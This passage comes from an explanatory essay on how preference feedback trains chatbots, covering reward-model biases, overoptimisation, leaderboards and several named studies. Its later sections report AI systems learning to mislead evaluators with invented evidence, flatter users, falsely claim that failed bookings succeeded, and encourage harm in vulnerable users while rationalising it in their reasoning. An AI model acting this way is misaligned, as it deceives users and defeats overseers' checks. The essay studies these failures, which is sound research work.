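Consistent errors are easier to avoid in a simulated shop, where a table lists each product's features, than in most real situations. Simulating what would happen to the tenant who asked about her notice period would require the terms of her contract. There may be no reliable way to predict the outcome of advice about a marriage or a career. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

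Even when a user sees the true outcome of her choice, she doesn't see what would have happened if she had chosen differently. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told her that only the $950 model met her requirement, and she bought it. The racks did adjust, so she had no reason to complain, and she never found out that she had paid $180 too much. The researchers also tested a version of hindsight that gives full information, including about the products the customer didn't buy, but real users rarely get that.

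Hindsight feedback must also come late enough. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how wrong a comparison between two courses of action can be if the rater sees only the first $N$ steps of what follows. Suppose that the benefit in each step can vary by at most $R$, and that each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. The error is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1-\gamma}$$

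With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.4 after 30. Waiting longer always lowers the limit, but a short wait guarantees little when important consequences come late. The tenant would probably have given the answer another thumbs-up if the company had asked her again after a week, because the landlord's bill took five weeks to arrive.

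## What do reward models learn from preference judgements?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rewards for two answers imply a probability $p$ that people would choose the one they did. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

$$L = -\ln p$$

If both answers get the same reward, $p$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and rises to 2.30 when $p$ is 0.1. The formula doesn't include people's reasons for choosing an answer. If a feature is more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, rewarding that feature lowers the loss, even if nobody chose an answer because of it.

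Suppose every pair has a longer and a shorter answer. In half the pairs, the longer answer is also more complete, and annotators pick it 80 per cent of the time. In the other half, the answers are equally complete, and annotators pick each equally often. Overall, annotators pick the longer answer 65 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5), even though none of them cares about length.

A reward model that could measure only length would learn to give the longer answer an extra ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62 points. A model that measured completeness perfectly would give no extra points for length. A more realistic model might detect only half of the differences in completeness. In the remaining pairs the longer answer wins 60 per cent of the time, so this model would still give it an extra 0.41 points.

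| What the reward model uses | Average loss | Choices predicted correctly | Extra reward for padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |
| Length | 0.65 | 65% | 0.62 |
| Length and some of the differences in completeness | 0.63 | 65% | 0.41 |
| Completeness | 0.60 | 65% | 0 |

Training favours completeness because it gives the lowest loss, but length is easier to measure and also reduces the loss somewhat. The last three models predict the same share of choices correctly, so a developer who checked only their accuracy on new pairs could not tell them apart. If someone padded an answer without adding information, two of the three would always give the padded version a higher reward, even though annotators would have no reason to prefer it.

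### Changing one feature at a time

A test for this problem needs pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be in both.

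Each feature had 100 pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a large public collection of preference data.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 per cent of pairs. They chose the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for people. They chose the answer with more jargon 48 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for people, so the problem was mainly that they didn't penalise jargon. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people in more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance.

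Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. The paper's agreement rates imply that people were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs and two in nine of the sycophancy pairs, while three people choosing at random would be unanimous about one time in four. Even an excellent reward model would therefore have disagreed with many of the majority votes. But noise does not explain why people preferred the shorter answers, because random choices would have moved the share of longer answers they chose towards 50 per cent.

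### Which biases come from people

The reward models and people both chose the more structured answer about 90 per cent of the time. The human choices in the training data showed a similar preference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the structured answer 65.5 per cent of the time when only one answer was structured. A developer who thinks its reward model scores lists too highly would therefore have to question the human judgements as well as the model.

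Training can still amplify a bias learned from people. If annotators prefer lists 65 per cent of the time when two answers are otherwise equal, a reward model that has learned this preference will give the list a higher reward every time. A developer who keeps the answer with the highest reward will then always choose the list from such a pair.

The sample of training data doesn't readily explain why the reward models favoured long and vague answers. In the worked example, the model learned to prefer longer answers because they won more often. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length had about the same correlation with human choices in the training sample as in their test, where people tended to prefer the shorter answer. The same was true of vagueness. These preferences may have come from the language models that developers had turned into reward models.

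The reward models chose the more sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did. Three commercial chatbots used as automatic judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

### Adding corrective pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. They took pairs of answers in which neither had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. Further training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature taught the models to associate the feature with rejection. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

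| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. Vagueness improved the most, but that result is less independent than the others because the researchers judged those pairs themselves instead of paying outside raters. The correction did not noticeably harm the models' general performance on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning.

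Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slight rises for sycophancy and structure to overcorrection, since the models had favoured these features no more than people did. The length example shows how this can happen. If the longer answer wins 650 of 1,000 pairs, adding 300 pairs in which it loses lowers its share to 50 per cent, and a model that measures only length stops rewarding it. Adding 600 such pairs instead lowers the share to 41 per cent, and the model starts to penalise long answers, including those that are long because they are complete.

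The right amount of correction also depends on the standard used to judge the models. Bharadwaj and colleagues used people's votes, and by that standard the models' strong preference for lists was nearly correct. The researchers did not test whether the lists made the answers more useful.

### Harmful answers and stereotypes

Developers can also train reward models on judgements about safety and honesty. Sharma and colleagues gave artificial prompts to a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model did not reliably discourage answers with more potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and sometimes preferred them. This does not show that it generally favoured such answers. But if a reward model favours a fault about as often as it penalises it, choosing the highest-reward answer out of several (best-of-n sampling) will leave the fault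 about as common as before.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether reward models prefer socially undesirable answers. The first version of their paper, *Misaligned by Reward*, covered five older reward models and two chatbots. Even the best of these preferred the safe answer in only 71 per cent of safety pairs, and the worst did so in 14 per cent. A revised version, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, covers 27 models and studies five leading ones in detail. In 88 to 95 per cent of cases, these five preferred actions that followed an unstated social norm, which suggests that the earlier failures on moral questions were largely due to weak models.

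Stereotypes remained a problem. One test offered two continuations of a short text, one stereotypical and one that went against the stereotype. Skywork-8B, one of the five, chose the stereotypical one 64 per cent of the time for gender and 58 per cent for occupations, but 43 per cent for race and 40 per cent for religion. These differences nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall rate of 51 per cent. Of 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the opposite.

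A reward model can also pass one test of a bias and fail another. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between sentences that differed only in the gender of a pronoun. But in the stereotype test, it chose the gender stereotype about two-thirds of the time, the highest rate of the five.

Avoiding stereotypes can lead a reward model to prefer irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes most strongly, but when the alternative was a sentence unrelated to the text, it chose the unrelated sentence 56 per cent of the time. Most of this effect disappeared when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, and the model then preferred the relevant sentence in about 87 per cent of pairs. Scores on such tests can therefore depend heavily on how researchers phrase the prompt.

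Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and occupations. The base language model may also matter. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores were better at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes, but this link disappeared when the researchers compared only models from the same base family. The researchers did not train any chatbots with these reward models, so the study doesn't show how much of the bias would reach users.

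On controversial topics, a reward model's preferences may match some people's views better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to take a group's perspective was not enough to fix this.

### Correctness and taste

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reward models did little better than chance at judging creative writing, although one might expect models that relied mainly on surface features to judge style well. Its test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, from poems to advertisements. An automatic filter removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest for creativity, style and emotional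 effect, and the researchers kept pairs with a clear difference in score.

Four ordinary reward models, which output only a number, ranked the higher-scoring text first 52.7 per cent of the time on average. Ying and colleagues contrast this with accuracies of up to 95 per cent on RewardBench and conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors.

One model, RM-Mistral-7B, was clearly better than chance even though the average was not, reaching 62.6 per cent in English. Two other models have almost identical English results in every genre, which suggests a copying error, but leaving out either model's English result would barely change the average.

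Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840. The medians were closer, at about 960 and 790 words. A strong preference for longer texts should have helped the reward models here, so their low scores suggest that they were not simply choosing the longer text.

Three other reward models wrote out their reasoning before judging. The best reached 81.8 per cent in English, but the three averaged about 65 per cent across both languages, and one scored 50.3 per cent in Chinese. Reasoning may help, but most of the advantage came from a single model.

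The comparison with RewardBench probably overstates how well reward models detect errors. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that the wrong answers in earlier tests were often made by deliberately spoiling good ones. For their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, they had a chatbot answer each question 32 times and used a program to check the answers. They then tested whether reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one from the same chatbot. The questions covered general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and following instructions.

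The best reward model chose correctly 69 per cent of the time. Two models took both this test and the writing test.

| Reward model | Preferred the correct answer | Preferred the better English text | Preferred the better Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 53% | 52% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 47% | 51% |

Both models were slightly better at judging correctness than taste, and the Gemma model's English figure is one of the two that may be copying errors. The smaller model's accuracy also varied by subject, from 70 per cent in mathematics to 52 per cent in code.

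Frick and colleagues included a simple baseline that scores verbose answers higher. It chose the correct answer only 46 per cent of the time overall and 31 per cent in code. A reward model that had learned to reward length would therefore often choose an incorrect program over a correct one.

### Predicting the results of training

A developer mainly wants to know whether a reward model will produce a good chatbot, but training a chatbot with every candidate reward model is expensive. Frick and colleagues trained one with each of nine reward models to find out which cheaper tests predicted how good the chatbots would be.

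The researchers started with the same chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for every reward model and had it write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer, labelled as preferred, with a random one of the others, labelled as rejected. They then trained the chatbot directly on these pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting chatbots without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

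The best of the nine chatbots scored 1216 on the site's scale and the original scored 1178, which means the best one would win about 55 per cent of votes between them. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. The gain over the original therefore ranged from modest to none, depending on the reward model.

The best predictor of the result was how often a reward model agreed with individual votes in a separate set of 16,038 Chatbot Arena comparisons. How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no correlation with the result. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the result, so choosing the highest-scoring model would have been a poor strategy. A reward model's performance in its weaker categories also predicted the result better than its average did, perhaps because a chatbot in training can exploit any area where the reward model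 judges badly.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the votes after training. This is based on only nine reward models, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many possible measures, and the best of many tends to look better than it is.

The study also used Chatbot Arena votes both to test the reward models and to judge the trained chatbots, so it shows how to predict approval rather than underlying quality. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for style, agreement with human votes predicted them slightly less well, while the tests of correctness predicted them as well as before.

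These results may not apply to other training methods. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a harder version of the original benchmark and compared its scores with results from best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The scores predicted best-of-n results well, which makes sense because both depend on picking the best of a few answers. With PPO, low-scoring reward models tended to produce worse chatbots, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced chatbots of similar quality. A developer using PPO could use the benchmark to rule out a poor reward model, but not to choose between decent ones.

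## What happens when an AI system is trained to win approval?

Training favours whatever answers earn the highest reward, including those that the reward overvalues. A simple model shows when this still improves quality. Suppose the reward for an answer is

$$r = q + a$$

where $q$ is underlying quality and $a$ is appearance, meaning everything that affects the reward but not how well the answer does its job. Across the answers a chatbot might write to one prompt, let both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and let them be independent.

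Best-of-16 sampling keeps the answer with the highest of 16 rewards. If rewards are normally distributed, the highest is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of $r$ is √2, or 1.41 points, so the chosen answer's reward is about 2.5 points above average. Quality and appearance vary equally, so each contributes half of that gain, or 1.25 points. Selecting by a perfect measure of quality would have raised quality by 1.77 points, so even a reward that is half appearance achieves most of the available improvement.

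If appearance varies twice as much as quality and the two have a correlation of −0.6, best-of-16 sampling makes the answers worse. This could happen with questions like the tenant's, where a definite answer with a letter attached looks better than correct advice to check the contract.

| Average effect of best-of-16 sampling | Independent, equal spread | Appearance varies twice as much, correlation −0.6 |
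|---|---|---|
| Reward | +2.50 | +2.85 |
| Appearance | +1.25 | +3.07 |
| Quality | +1.25 | −0.22 |

A developer who looked only at the reward would think that selection had worked better in the harmful case. Checking the quality of some answers would reveal the problem, because the reward ranks a random pair of answers correctly only 46 per cent of the time in that case, compared with 75 per cent in the other.

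In general, the average change in quality is

$$\Delta q = m_n\,\sigma_q\,\frac{\sigma_q + \rho\,\sigma_a}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $m_n$ is the expected highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and appearance, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Selection improves quality whenever $\rho$ is greater than $-\sigma_q/\sigma_a$, or equivalently, whenever the reward correlates positively with quality among the available answers. For example, if the standard deviation of appearance is twice that of quality, $\rho$ must be above −0.5.

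In this model, drawing more answers increases $m_n$, from 1.77 for 16 answers to 3.24 for 1,000. This strengthens the reward's effect on quality, whether good or bad, without reversing it. In practice, quality can rise at first and then fall, so the relationship between reward and quality must change as the rewards become more extreme.

### How far can a developer push a reward model?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

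The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept going up. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ is 1.35 for 16 answers and 3.16 for 60,000. The gains in gold score closely followed

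$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early gains, $\beta$ reflects how fast errors eat into them, and both depend on the reward model.

For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, choosing from 16 answers would gain 0.90 points, choosing from about 147 would gain the maximum of 1.00, and choosing from 60,000 would gain only 0.66. Most of the benefit comes early, so a developer who stops well before the peak loses little. With reinforcement learning (RL), the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

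The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons both raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from that point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score achievable at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

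If the smaller model's errors were independent noise, the gold score would always rise with the reward, as in the first selection example. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model that has learned to favour longer answers, as in the previous section, may keep rewarding length after it has stopped improving the answers.

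Collecting new judgements during training and retraining the reward model on them should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that, in reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

These curves show the damage from a reward model that predicts its raters' preferences badly. When the gold score falls, the raters would like the answers less, so new ratings would reveal the problem. But if raters wrongly approve of confident errors, those errors raise the gold score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this second source of overoptimisation.

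*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in direct preference optimisation and related methods, even though these need no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

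More preference data helps, but only slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 choices made by a larger gold model with 70 billion parameters. They used each reward model to select from up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score that any amount of selection achieved. Their theory predicts that this peak gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 40 per cent.

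The measured peaks fitted this pattern closely. For the smallest reward models, a formula based on $\ln M$ fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The pattern still held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the choices. No people took part, so this study also leaves out mistakes that raters make consistently.

### Does training make errors harder to spot?

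*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people evaluate a model's work before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The answer key for the reading task came from people who had read the passage without a time limit, and the key for the programming task was a set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

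The researchers trained the question-answering model, based on Llama-2-7B, once with a reward model that predicted people's judgements of such arguments and once with a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

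Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
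|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups while correctness barely changed. The last column is the false positive rate on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The detection rate $d$ in the approval formula above fell from 0.70 to 0.52 for programs and by more for questions.

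In the task-specific setup, wrong judgements rose by 15.6 points, but approval rose by only 6.0. If correctness stayed the same, evaluators must also have rejected more of the correct answers. Training in this setup seems to have made wrong answers more convincing and also made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator tried, even when it failed most of the full set. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

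Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiments. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF uses rewards with the same flaws.

### Bugs in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found major bugs. Their post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, appeared in the blog track of ICLR 2026, a year after the same machine-learning conference published the original paper.

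Researchers who reran the code first noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. A model that does this gets about half the questions right, regardless of what it has read. They traced the behaviour to two faults in the question-answering experiment.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code allowed fewer than 500 for the model's input, so the model rarely had the information it needed. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones as not enough to determine the answer. The model could therefore do little more than guess and make the guess sound good.

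The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. They therefore could not check a quotation or reward a correct reading. They could reward only arguments that sounded right. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on examples without the passage.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the first fault. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to check.

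Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the reward models' information was deliberately limited because real supervisors cannot check everything, and that judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either. But those judges had other help, such as debates between models or a tool that verified quotations. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study did have the passage, so the reward models had much less information than the people they were meant to imitate. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage but gives no reason, so Chandna and colleagues are not quite right that the paper never mentions these choices.

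Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one of the three setups, the one with the general reward model. They gave both models the complete passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50. An appendix to the post gives the rise as 36 to 70 per cent. Reward and accuracy improved together, so the rerun did not support the original claim.

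A further run kept the new model and instructions but brought back the faults that left text missing. Accuracy ended little better than guessing, so most of the improvement depended on fixing those faults. But the original pattern, in which accuracy fell as the reward rose, did not return. The older model or its instructions must therefore have contributed to that pattern, although Chandna and colleagues say elsewhere in the post that the missing text entirely explains it. They could not afford the runs needed to separate the effects of the model and the instructions.

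They did not repeat the human evaluations either, so it is unknown whether correctly run training makes the remaining errors more convincing. This could happen even as accuracy improves. Suppose accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 47 to 70 per cent, as in the original study. The share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from 24 to 20 per cent. Users would be better off overall, but checking any particular answer would be less useful than before.

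The other two setups have not been tested with corrected code either. The task-specific reward model had the same faults, so there is little reason to trust its result more. The programming result is more trustworthy, because two easy tests can detect at least some incorrect programs and most of the problem descriptions were complete.

The evaluators in the original study approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the bugs do not change that result, but they do change its likely cause. The question-answering experiments are good evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its grader can identify the correct answer, but poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

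### Thumbs and hearts in deployed chatbots

The best-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI later said that its A/B test had suggested users liked the new version and that its automated evaluations had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results.

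The testers turned out to be right. The A/B test was a weak check because it partly counted the same thumbs ratings as the training reward. OpenAI concluded that these ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This does not isolate the ratings as the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things, and OpenAI suspected that the combination caused the problem. To measure the effect of the thumbs ratings, OpenAI would have needed to train an otherwise identical version without them.

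In a comparison of this kind, Meta trained versions of its Llama 3 model on "love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to messages from the Meta AI chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages receive one. Hearts are most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often add them when saying goodbye.

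The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight placed on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). All three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Finally, the researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

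The version with a weight of 0.1 got 9.7 per cent more hearts than the one trained without them, and the version with 0.3 got 28 per cent more. If the usual rate of 0.1 per cent applied, a million messages would yield about 1,000 hearts. The smaller increase would then be about two standard errors and the larger about six, so the evidence for the larger effect is much stronger.

In manual checks, the most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Too much weight on hearts also led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which drew hearts because users tend to add one at the end of a conversation. A 28 per cent increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, but the change in tone could affect every user. Hearts alone cannot show whether the users who didn't click liked the new tone.

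Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. Helpfulness fell further with the higher weight, while safety fell by similar amounts. The paper's introduction nevertheless says that the method maintained helpfulness and safety. Because the chatbots differed only in the weight on hearts, this is good evidence that training on hearts caused the changes. It is weaker evidence that pleasing users conflicts with helping them, because more weight on hearts leaves less of the training effort for the other goals, and Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together. They also measured helpfulness and safety with reward models, which can be wrong.

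Training for heart reactions conflicted more directly with safety. Users rarely add a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even if refusing is right, so the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to users coming back. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of using the chatbot again in days 8 to 14. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to add hearts and to return.

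The reward model also accurately predicted which of ten earlier chatbots would get more hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. But Meta had not trained those chatbots to earn hearts, so the result does not show that the predictions would be as accurate for chatbots trained to earn them. Han and colleagues recommend using the predictions only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the predictions mainly capture positive tone.

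### Training on feedback from vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could happen if some users rewarded harmful behaviour. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Carroll also co-wrote the re-examination of Wen and colleagues' study.

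In the therapy conversations, one of four kinds, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave better ratings to a chatbot that supported them, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views. In a third kind, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave higher ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.

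The booking conversations resemble Lang and colleagues' example of hidden errors. A user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed with an error the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather.

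The chatbot showed almost no harmful behaviour at the start, except in its advice about risky choices, but the behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The simulated ratings were the only training signal, so the experiment isolates them well as the cause. But Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward such behaviour, so the results don't show how often real users do. They call the setup for the risky choices unrealistic, and they expect many real users seeking therapy to value hard truths over validation.

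The researchers therefore ran the therapy conversations again with a mixture of users, most of whom gave sensible ratings and a minority of whom were easy to influence. The chatbot could infer which users were easy to influence from background information about them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to respond appropriately to the rest.

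A sensible majority doesn't prevent this. Suppose that 98 users in 100 give a thumbs-up only to sensible advice and the other two only to encouragement of harm. A chatbot that always gives sensible advice gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that always encourages harm gets two. A chatbot that can tell the users apart can get all 100. The majority's ratings protect the vulnerable users only if the chatbot has to treat everyone alike. A company watching the approval rate would see it rise from 98 to 100 per cent and would probably take this as a small improvement.

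Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity may not reveal the problem either, since the manipulative chatbots often scored no worse on them than before training. When the researchers let a chatbot write out its reasoning, it often justified the behaviour that training had rewarded, so reading the reasoning would not reliably have exposed the manipulation.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the harmful behaviour. Mixing safety examples into the training had little effect on it but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give a company false confidence. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the chatbot then learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter missed.

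## What do preference leaderboards and automatic judges show?

Arena, the comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks AI models by which answers its visitors prefer. Developers also test unreleased models there and can release the one visitors like best, so votes can affect which model is released even if no model is trained on them.

### From votes to scores

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to these votes and reports the scores on a scale like the one for chess ratings. On the usual version of that scale, a lead of $D$ points gives an expected win rate of

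$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of votes, leaving ties aside. The leading models are much closer together. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models for prompts about software and IT, and 22 points separated the first from the fifteenth. The first would win about 53 per cent of votes against the fifteenth.

Arena gives each model a rank and a range of ranks it could plausibly hold. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst possible rank also counts every other model whose interval overlaps the model's own. The range allows for noise in the votes but not for bias.

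Since May 2026, Arena has collected some votes by turning one in ten conversations with a single model into a comparison between two random models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry formula.

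### Adjusting for style

Arena had already used the same technique for style. In August 2024, its operators wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. With length alone, the formula becomes

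$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)}} \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

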